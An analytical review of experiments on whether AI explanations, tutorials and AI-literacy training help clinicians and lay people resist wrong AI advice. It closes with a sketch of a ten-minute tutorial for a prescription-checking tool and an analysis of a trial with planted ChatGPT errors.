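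Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, from 1 to 7. An explanation can score well even when the advice is wrong, for instance if it correctly describes a shadow at the base of the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease.

Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. The worst combination was wrong advice with a mostly true text explanation. In that case, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

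Participants liked text explanations best. Nearly four in five ranked them first or second of the four versions, while heatmaps ranked last on average, below the version with no explanation. Participants also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice from the same model.

Participants missed the most errors with the explanation they found easiest to use, which is close to the opposite of what the comprehension account predicts. Whether the content was correct also mattered less for text than for heatmaps, as one would expect if people responded partly to the presence of a fluent explanation. Participants did read the text, taking 42.8 seconds per X-ray with it and 36.0 seconds without any explanation. They also had an incentive to be accurate, since the most accurate fifth received double pay.

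Content did matter for the other formats. When right advice came with a largely correct explanation, or wrong advice with a poor one, participants who saw both text and heatmap did better than those without an explanation. The paper reports this gain as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. This supports the missing-evidence account, because participants did better when the quality of the explanation reflected the quality of the advice. But a reader who does not know whether the advice is right cannot know whether the explanation matches it.

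### Knowing medicine or knowing explanations?

People can also judge advice by checking it against what they know about the disease, whether or not they understand the explanation. In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that compared people with and without this knowledge. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, and primary care doctors listed possible diagnoses for a skin condition. The AI gave its prediction either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation from a language model.

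DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4% when they received correct advice with a written explanation, more than with the other formats. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation, compared with 14.6% when they saw only the prediction. The explanation therefore accounted for almost a third of the loss. Lay people often found explanations convincing even when the researchers had deliberately made them poor, and Zewe adds that vague or generic ones convinced them more. A deliberately poor explanation is unlikely to have improved readers' understanding, so this is some of the strongest evidence that explanations work by persuasion.

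Bad advice misled doctors much less than lay people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that doctors' accuracy stayed steady even when the bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Xu's team also tested medical students and found that resistance to bad advice increased with clinical experience. Xu's explanation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

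This fits the result for trainee radiologists given badly wrong estimates of cancer risk, which hardly affected the advanced group. But the doctors and lay people in Xu's experiment had different tasks. A doctor who lists several diagnoses can add the AI's wrong suggestion without dropping the right one, whereas someone who has to call a mole cancerous or harmless can give only one answer. This difference may have partly protected the doctors.

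Explanations did not clearly make the doctors more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. DHInsights reports that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had the explanation. That could be useful, since a doctor who is rightly unsure can ask for a second opinion.

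At the other end of the range of experience are students who have not yet started on the wards. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 of them to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none while answering 25 multiple-choice questions. The misleading explanations often started from true premises and drew a false conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news article about the trial, gives these figures:

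| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading option | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. With correct explanations, students were more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones, but with misleading explanations they were about equally confident in both.

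Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices the harm from misleading explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones, but the imbalance is oddly large. Multiplying the first two rows of the table shows that about 20% of all answers in the group without explanations were the misleading option, compared with about 64% in the misleading group. Misleading explanations therefore increased the share of answers they favoured by 44 percentage points, while correct explanations increased the share of right answers by only 2. Persuasion alone should have worked in both directions, as it did for the lay people and the 257 students. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to an answer.

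The students also knew very little to begin with, since 21% is about what guessing among five options would yield. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the trial resembled an exam more than clinical work. The trial shows how easily a plausible argument can mislead people who cannot check it, and a tutorial on explanation types would not have enabled these students to do so.

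### Errors in plain sight

Clinicians sometimes miss an error even when the explanation exposes it. The best-known example is from 2023, before most research had turned to explanations written by language models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of patients with respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

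According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a reasonably accurate AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with heatmaps. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, even though the heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

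Clinicians had the evidence they needed to reject the model's score. The colour lay outside the lungs, so they could have concluded that the model was not using the lungs and ignored its score. That takes some knowledge of what a heatmap shows, and Jabbour herself attributed the problem to understanding, saying that clinicians have to grasp what the explanation conveys. This experiment supports the comprehension account more strongly than any other discussed here. A single sentence of instruction, such as "if the colour is outside the lungs, disregard the score", might have been enough.

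But clinicians would have made the same mistakes if they had barely glanced at the heatmap, or if its mere presence had reassured them. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study did make some use of poor explanations to recognise wrong advice, at least when they had text and a heatmap together. One reason may be that they were asked after every X-ray how far the explanation had helped them decide whether the AI was right, which drew their attention to the explanation in a way that ordinary work does not.

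In Han, Ouyang and colleagues' *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card with an area of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray.

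The card was a short guide to checking the patient's image. It contained no information about how the AI had reached its advice, and there was in fact no AI, because the researchers had written the advice themselves. The guide made checking easier and gave participants something relevant to find, so it should help under both the effort account and the missing-evidence account. However, the main results concern where participants looked, and someone can look at an X-ray again and still accept the wrong answer.

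### A gain that came from right advice

Explanations sometimes improve experienced clinicians' decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

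Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored highest, 12.2 percentage points above those working alone and 7.2 points above those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues infer that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step explanations did not seem to help radiologists catch more errors than minimal explanations did. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4% of cases and the barely explained version in 30.6%. Step-by-step reasoning compared well only with a list of five possible diagnoses, whose wrong first suggestion radiologists followed in 63% to 80% of cases. The list was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning, so the amount of reading cannot explain this difference. Spitzer and colleagues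 suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this also removes cases in which the advice could have made the most difference. When they analyzed all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct, the group given step-by-step reasoning still did better than the group given little explanation.

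So the explanations may well have helped, but mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. That is useful, and it also seems to have been the main effect of explanations in the prescription experiment.

### Is familiarity enough?

None of these experiments measured how well people understood an explanation type and then compared those who understood it well with those who didn't. The closest is a small ultrasound study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, because its explanations were new to all the participants. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the ages of 65 fetuses from images of their heads. They normally measure the head and use a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye. They made their estimates first alone, then at least a day later with the AI's estimate, and then at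 least a day after that with both the AI's estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of earlier images, on the principle that "this looks like that".

None of the ten participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. They received written instructions and a video on how to interpret the explanations, so in effect they all had a tutorial. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second drop was not statistically significant. With the explanation, six people improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6.

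Neither age, experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. People who said that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, which Nicolson and colleagues take as a sign that users could tell when explanations were useful. There is a less flattering interpretation. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so simply agreeing with it more often would usually have made a person more accurate. One participant, who said the explanations had improved their trust and understanding, went from agreeing with the AI on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another lost interest in the AI because of the explanations. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. (Agreement is not the whole story, since a third person improved by 7.1 days while still agreeing with the AI on only 37% of images.)

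Nicolson and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity may have made the explanations take more mental effort to use. They did not measure that effort, and participants took about as long per image with explanations as without. One person still found the explanations "very confusing" after the instructions and the video, because the highlighted areas often seemed unrelated to the image. More practice might have helped, but it is also possible that this person understood the comparison well enough and that it really was a poor one.

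In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP, to look for common problems in a dataset and a model, and then surveyed 197 more. Even these data scientists, who work with such models for a living, often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

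This does not refute the comprehension account, because the data scientists had not understood the charts either. But their work had given them far more exposure to models and data than any hospital tutorial could offer, and they still did not understand the charts. They also trusted charts they could not describe, as the persuasion account predicts.

A tutorial of a few minutes is therefore unlikely to teach pharmacists to read SHAP charts reliably. It might still teach them things that require no technical knowledge, such as that wrong advice can be explained as fluently as correct advice, or that a chart based on last month's kidney test cannot show that the kidneys failed this week. But knowing this may not lead them to check the kidneys when thirty prescriptions are waiting.

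## What can a tutorial teach, and does it change reliance in experiments?

Naiseh and colleagues included "support training and learning" among their five design principles in 2021. Before users start working with a tool, they should learn how to interpret its explanations and when these are most useful. They should also be able to keep learning while they use it, for example by writing notes on explanations, saving them for comparison and sharing them with colleagues. To counter careless habits, Naiseh and colleagues suggest telling users what can go wrong if they skip an explanation.

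As support, they cite *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) and write that training clinicians reduced their errors. But that study was a set of interviews in which Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI assistant before, during and after seeing its predictions on prostate cancer. The answers can help someone decide what to put in a tutorial, but they cannot show that a tutorial reduces errors.

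A tutorial might teach people how to read an explanation or where the model is weak, or give them practice on cases that include wrong advice. Testing whether tutorials work requires experiments that compare people who had one with people who did not. None of the experiments below tested clinicians on clinical decisions, so their results may not hold for pharmacists.

### How to read an explanation

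A lesson on factor weights could help the pharmacist with the patient from the previous section whose kidneys had failed since the last test on record. The pharmacist would learn that the bar marked "kidney function −8" means the model counted kidney function in the patient's favour.

But the pharmacist would still have to look at the bar and find out from another source that the patient's kidneys had failed. The lesson could even do harm if the chart seems more authoritative once the pharmacist has learned to read it.

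*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether people can learn to use an explanation. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews from a collection of 1,600, half written by real guests and half by people paid to imagine a stay. A simple model classified 86% of the reviews correctly, using patterns that people rarely notice. For example, it associated the word "Chicago" with fake reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places.

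Some participants read a list of rules, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Others judged ten example reviews. After each one, they saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the words that led to that prediction, colored red for fake and green for genuine. Another group got both the rules and the examples.

In the first of three experiments, 480 crowd workers each judged 20 new reviews without help from the AI. Five groups of 80 were each given a different tutorial, and a sixth group of 80 was given none. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group and got about 60% right, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two of them. In another experiment, a different 480 people judged reviews with the important words highlighted, and half of these people were given a tutorial first. The tutorial raised accuracy with each of three highlighting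 methods, so people can learn to use an explanation more effectively.

This is still not evidence about reliance, because participants in that experiment saw the highlighting but not the model's verdict, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. In the remaining experiment, many participants did see the verdict, and they trusted right predictions more than wrong ones. But all 480 had taken the tutorial, so we can't tell whether it caused this. Their accuracy of about 70% was close to what Lai and Tan had found in an earlier experiment without a proper tutorial.

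The tutorial also never showed participants the model failing, because the model happened to be right on all ten examples. That flaw would matter in a hospital. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were also shown ten correct suggestions first, and they later followed many wrong ones.

Lai and colleagues also watched 16 engineering students use the tutorials while thinking aloud. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake, and seven memorised words or patterns, such as "Chicago is deceptive". But in a review of a New York hotel, a comparison with Chicago could be a detail that only a real traveller would mention. A pharmacist who memorises that a long platelet bar means danger, without learning what the bar measures, could make a similar mistake.

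Clinicians might gain less from a tutorial than the crowd workers did. Lai and colleagues distinguish models that discover patterns people don't know from models that imitate what people can already do. The hotel model is the first type, so its explanations contained something new to learn. A prescription checker mostly applies knowledge that pharmacists already have. Explanations of such a model are useful mainly for finding its faults, and a tutorial that uses only correct examples gives no practice in that.

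A sentence or two of instruction may be enough for a simple display. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, explained to 196 people the difference between a model's accuracy on test data and on validation data, then asked them to rate two models. One scored 99% and 80%, the other 95% and 90%. Participants rated the second as more trustworthy, which was the right judgement because the first may have memorised its data. This doesn't show that the lesson worked, since every participant received it and anyone who ignored it and averaged the two figures would also have favoured the second model. Some participants asked for a video instead of text.

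The ultrasound and pill-checking studies described earlier did use videos, but every participant watched one, so those studies cannot show whether a video helps.

### Where the model is weak

A pharmacist who knows where a tool tends to fail can check those cases more carefully, even without understanding its explanations. Suppose 20 of every 100 prescriptions are for patients with failing kidneys, and the tool is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. It will make about 8 errors on those 20 prescriptions and 4 on the other 80. A pharmacist who thoroughly checks only those 20 could catch two-thirds of the tool's errors.

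This works only if someone has measured the tool's accuracy for each group and the pharmacist can recognise the group. It would not help with the patient whose record still lists healthy kidneys. The information can also go out of date when the supplier updates the model. A general warning that the tool makes mistakes does not identify which prescriptions to check. Clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice despite such a warning.

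General lessons about AI are part of AI literacy training, which the next section covers. Their results with students appear mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one such lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study by Aru and others in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT answers.

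The pathologists in *Hello AI* asked for the model's known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and its design objective, as well as the reasons for individual predictions.

For the prescription tool, the point of view might be one hospital's rule about how low a platelet count can safely be. A pharmacist at a hospital with a stricter rule would know to distrust some of the tool's "confirm" marks. The design objective might be to let through as few dangerous prescriptions as possible, even if that means many false alarms. Then "reject" is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, and "confirm" is stronger evidence of safety.

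Clinicians' requests are a sensible starting point for a tutorial. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed another 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce such systems. Writing the material can also help developers, because they have to find out where a model fails before they can tell pharmacists. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, by Cai, Winter and colleagues, describes how preparing training materials for an AI assistant that grades prostate cancer changed a team's understanding of what users needed.

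Some evidence suggests that telling people about a model's weaknesses can change what they do. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief lesson warned people that a model may perform differently on different data. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. This is the closest match to the kidney example, since participants learned about a particular weakness and relied less on the model where it applied. However, a warning that made people doubt all of the model's advice would also reduce over-reliance, so we also need to know whether participants still followed the model's advice when it was right.

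The same pair followed this with *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022). He and colleagues quote them as concluding that tutorials in a suitable form can help "some people" rely on models more appropriately.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared five introductions to an AI system for detecting skin cancer. The 418 participants were a representative sample of the British public. For each of 15 skin lesions, they saw the system's output, which included a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heatmap. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

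| Introduction | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions the system was confident about |
| Negative examples | Two predictions it was unsure about |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction |

It made no difference whether the examples were positive or negative. The limitations group and the low-information group gave different ratings for both trust in individual predictions and estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between each rating and the system's actual performance, using six benchmarks. The two groups' calibration differed on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues found no difference in overall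 trust in the system, measured by questionnaire at the end, after adjusting for participants' general willingness to trust AI.

The fairest test of disclosing limitations compares that group with the full-disclosure group, whose introduction differed only in the demonstration. Ventura and colleagues report no significant difference between these two groups, so the difference they did find could have come from the examples, the demonstration or both.

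They also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. There were five sets of 15 cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated participants' trust was, while the introduction explained about 3% more. But much of this difference could come from the way calibration was measured. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 is perfectly calibrated on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on one where it is right half the time, without having noticed anything about either set. The gap was much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

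Participants never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance. They were also lay people, who could hardly tell from a photograph whether the system was wrong. A dermatologist who learned that blurred photographs mislead the system could check for blur and then examine the patient's skin. The result is therefore weak evidence of what clinicians would do, but it suggests that disclosing limitations will not reliably calibrate trust by itself.

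### Practice on planted errors

Clinicians often learn by working through cases, and a tutorial can teach them to use an AI tool the same way. A pharmacist, for example, judges a prescription, sees the tool's recommendation, makes a final decision and then learns the right answer. The designers make some recommendations wrong on purpose, so that the pharmacist experiences what the tool's errors look like and how easy they are to miss. Someone who overlooked a required dose reduction during the tutorial may remember to look for one later.

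He and colleagues tested this with 249 lay people, who answered multiple-choice logic questions first alone and then with AI advice. They answered six questions, then four practice questions, then six more. The advice was wrong on two questions in each set of six and on two of the practice questions. Half the participants got feedback on the practice questions, which showed the right answer and, if they had chosen another, explained why theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same practice questions without feedback.

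The main aim was to correct people's opinion of their own ability. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right. He and colleagues found no significant overall change in reliance or accuracy among those who received feedback. They then separated the people who had underrated themselves on the first set from those who had overrated themselves.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
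|---|---|---|
| **People who had underrated themselves** | | |
| Correct answers | 73% | 55% |
| Switched to right advice when first wrong | 68% | 45% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 72% | 30% |
| **People who had overrated themselves** | | |
| Correct answers | 46% | 51% |
| Switched to right advice when first wrong | 24% | 36% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 29% | 52% |

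On these figures, the practice made people who had underrated themselves worse at handling both right and wrong advice. People who had overrated themselves seem to have improved at both, but the improvement did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. He et al. suggest that the first group learned they were better than they had thought and then felt superior to the AI.

Luck is a simpler explanation for much of this. People who score higher on a set than they expected have often been lucky, and those who score lower have often been unlucky. That luck tends not to carry over to the next set, so the first group would usually get worse and the second group better even if the practice had no effect. Both groups did move towards the study's average accuracy of 57%. The table compares the same people before and after, and leaves out those who practised without feedback, so it cannot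 separate the effect of feedback from the effect of luck.

Drift towards the average does not easily explain why the two groups changed places in resisting wrong advice. Among people who had underrated themselves, the rate of resisting it fell from 72% to 30%, while the other group ended at 52%. But each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice per set, so these percentages are very noisy.

In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), the practice focused on finding the AI's errors. The 234 participants judged hotel reviews, again with and without AI advice, and saw the ten words that had most influenced the AI. A control group had no practice. The others worked through eight reviews, four of which came with wrong advice. They said whether the advice was right and corrected the colouring of any words that seemed wrongly marked. They then learned whether they had judged the advice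 correctly and which words they had missed.

He et al. expected this to make people more selective about when to follow the AI. Instead, people relied on it less, and their reliance did not become more appropriate. They also underestimated its accuracy, especially if they had seen its weaknesses early in the practice.

That reaction is understandable when half of the practice advice is wrong. Suppose a pharmacist initially believes that a tool is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get 9 of 10 cases right. After eight practice cases in which the tool is wrong four times, it is as if they had seen 13 right answers in 18, so they would now estimate its accuracy at 72%. If the tool's true accuracy is 90%, the practice has made their trust less calibrated, even though they drew a sensible conclusion from what they saw.

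General suspicion can cost more than it saves. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 prescriptions, and a tutorial makes a pharmacist 10 percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation. The pharmacist will reject 2 more of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 8 more of the 80 right ones, and so make 6 fewer correct decisions. For accuracy to improve, the over-reliance rate has to fall by more than four points for every point that the under-reliance rate rises. (A hospital might still accept the trade if following wrong advice did more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.)

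Practice may work better for pharmacists than for the people in these experiments, because a pharmacist can check the dose against the protocol. People without help do little better than guessing at recognising fake reviews, so participants who had learned to be suspicious had little to go on in deciding which advice to reject. In the practice reviews, participants also had to recolour words according to the researchers' guidelines, which is a different skill from checking a recommendation against the evidence.

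The experiments were also easier than hospital work because participants used what they had learned within minutes and had no other tasks waiting. A pharmacist may not meet a similar error until weeks after the tutorial.

### More confident or more skilled?

A tutorial can leave people feeling more capable than they are. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, 74% of the people who took a tutorial said it was useful, but they then judged only about 60% of reviews correctly. The most popular version, which combined rules and examples, was rated useful by about 90% of people. It led to no better results than ten randomly chosen examples, which significantly fewer people found useful. A hospital that chose a tutorial based on staff preference could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

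Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study also felt they understood the skin cancer system. They rated their understanding at 5.65 out of 7 after the introduction and 5.62 after judging 15 cases, but their trust did not become better calibrated over those cases. Some clinicians in Naiseh's think-aloud study made the same mistake.

Overconfidence can increase or decrease reliance. A pharmacist who now feels able to read the charts may accept a recommendation because its chart looks reasonable, without opening the record. Another, pleased at having caught a planted error, may start rejecting good advice. Both would probably rate the tutorial highly.

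A hospital has to measure confidence and skill separately to detect this. Suppose that before the tutorial, a pharmacist expects to catch 6 of 10 wrong recommendations and catches 5. After the tutorial, the pharmacist expects to catch 9 of another 10 and catches 6. The pharmacist now catches one more error but expects to catch three more, so the gap between confidence and skill has grown from one error to three. The test also needs correct recommendations, because anyone could catch every error by rejecting everything.

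Feedback on people's own answers may help them calibrate their confidence. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who had misjudged their score on the first set were off by an average of 1.67 questions out of six before the feedback and 1.14 after it. But this group excluded everyone who had judged their first score correctly, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

### A ten-minute tutorial for the prescription checker

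The example below shows one way to combine these elements in ten minutes, using invented figures for the tool. Time is the main constraint, and three practice cases will take about five minutes at the pace of Naiseh's experiment.

In the first minute of the tutorial, the pharmacist learns that the tool was right on 80 of the last 100 prescriptions this hospital tested it on, that it follows this hospital's limits for blood counts, and that its makers set it to raise too many alarms rather than too few. The pathologists asked for this kind of information, but none of the studies above tested whether it improves decisions.

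**Minutes 2 and 3: how to read the displays.** These corrections address mistakes that clinicians made in Naiseh's studies, or that the displays invite.

| Display | Likely misreading | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: 44% | A good value | There are only two possible marks, so the other is more likely to be right |
| Blood tests rank first in the global weights | Only blood tests matter | The ranking is an average, and an allergy could decide this case |
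| Platelet count +30 | The "reject" is secure | The score is 53 and the limit is 50, so it is a close call |
| With platelets of 75, the mark would be "confirm" | 75 is the safety limit | It applies only to this patient, with everything else unchanged |

Lai and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn to use an explanation better, but the participants were lay people reading hotel reviews. No experiment discussed here shows that correcting these misreadings leads clinicians to reject more wrong advice.

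Minute 4 covers where the tool fails. The pharmacist sees the example of the patient with kidney failure, with the "confirm" mark and the month-old kidney test, and learns to check the test's date before accepting "confirm". The screen also lists information the tool never receives, such as a nosebleed this morning, and shows a warning that wrong recommendations can come with convincing explanations. Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment offers some support for naming a specific weakness, because their lesson reduced over-reliance where the weakness applied.

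**Minutes 5 to 9: three cases with feedback.** The pharmacist makes a decision on each before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards.

The first recommendation is a correct "reject". Its explanation, that the mark would have been "confirm" if the patient were 29, is unhelpful. The pharmacist should still accept the recommendation, because a poor explanation does not make it wrong. Starting with a correct recommendation also avoids the early exposure to errors that may have discouraged participants in *To Err Is AI!*.

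In the second case, a woman is due to start another cycle of palbociclib, the breast cancer drug from Naiseh's sample case. Her neutrophil count has recovered after a second treatment delay, and the doctor has prescribed the usual 125 mg. The tool marks this "confirm" and explains that the count is now high enough to treat. That is true, but after a second delay the dose should fall to 100 mg. The feedback points to the two delays in the record, which the explanation left out.

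The third recommendation is a correct "confirm" with a certainty of 55%. The pharmacist should check the record, find nothing wrong and accept. This case is meant to discourage pharmacists from treating low certainty as a reason to reject. The feedback then repeats that the tool is right on about 80 prescriptions in 100, because three cases are far too few to judge its accuracy.

This part of the tutorial is the longest and has the least encouraging evidence. Neither experiment with practice cases improved reliance overall, and one reduced it. The argument for including it is that pharmacists, unlike the participants in those experiments, have the knowledge to check the advice. That argument is plausible, but these studies did not test it.

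At minute 10, the pharmacist writes down how many of ten wrong recommendations they would expect to catch. A few weeks later, the hospital tests them on new cases that mix right and wrong recommendations, then shows them their results. It should give the same cases to colleagues who have not yet taken the tutorial, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the tutorial made any difference.

If a hospital had only two minutes for the tutorial, it should keep minute 4. A pharmacist can follow the advice to "check the date of the kidney test" without learning to read a chart, and it directs their suspicion to the prescriptions the tool is most likely to get wrong. The hospital would have to revise the advice whenever the supplier changed the model, because the new model may make different errors.

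## Do clinicians trained in AI still follow flawed recommendations?

A tutorial prepares pharmacists for one tool. AI literacy training teaches how AI systems work and fail in general, so clinicians could in principle apply it to any tool, including a chatbot without a tutorial. The best evidence on whether this training stops clinicians from following wrong advice comes from a trial in Pakistan.

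### Forty-four trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

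Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited the result of an electromyogram, an electrical test of the muscles. The case description given to the physicians included no such test, so they only had to compare the advice with the description to catch the invented result. One would expect a course on evaluating AI output to teach this kind of check.

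Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the marking scheme. Participants earned marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top choice, and the next steps they proposed. A second score covered only the top choice.

| | All six recommendations unaltered | Three of six flawed | Adjusted difference |
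|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top-choice score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The preprint gives 95% confidence intervals of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the first loss and 10.0 to 26.6 for the second. Both losses are larger than the raw differences (11.6 and 14.4 points) because the researchers adjusted them statistically.

MedPath's copy of the registry entry shows that a reasonable alternative earned half marks, so the top-choice score is not quite the share of correct diagnoses. But the scores vary almost exactly as much as they would if every answer had earned full marks or none, so half marks must have been rare. Roughly one in four top choices was wrong in the group given flawed advice, compared with one in ten in the other group.

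### How much did they lose on the flawed cases?

These averages include three cases on which both groups had unaltered advice. If the planted errors did no harm on those three, the whole loss fell on the other three:

Loss per flawed case = 14.0 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points

This is an inference from the averages, and the trial did not measure it. The same calculation gives a loss of about 37 points for the top choice. With the unadjusted differences, the losses would be about 23 and 29 points.

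The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A physician who noticed the invented electromyogram might have distrusted the next sound recommendation, or spent so long checking that little time was left for the other patients. Some of the loss would then come from the sound cases, and the loss per flawed case would be below 28 points. If noticing an error instead made physicians more careful and improved their work on the sound cases, the loss per flawed case would be above 28 points.

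Some physicians may never have seen the errors. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% took no advice, the 28-point loss per flawed case would be about 40 points among those who did (28 ÷ 0.7).

Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool with that error rate. If a tool were wrong on one case in twenty, a loss of 28 points per flawed case would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. That drop would be easy to miss in a hospital's overall results, though the errors would still matter to the patients affected. Physicians might also catch a smaller share of the errors if errors were rare.

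### The missing comparison groups

All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, as Bihorac also points out. Untrained physicians might have lost more than the 28 points per flawed case that these physicians lost, which would mean the course reduced the harm from flawed recommendations. They might also have lost the same amount, or even less if the course made physicians more comfortable with ChatGPT and so more inclined to follow it.

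*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the trial as showing that AI literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. That wording is fair, but it does not mean that training is ineffective, which the trial did not test.

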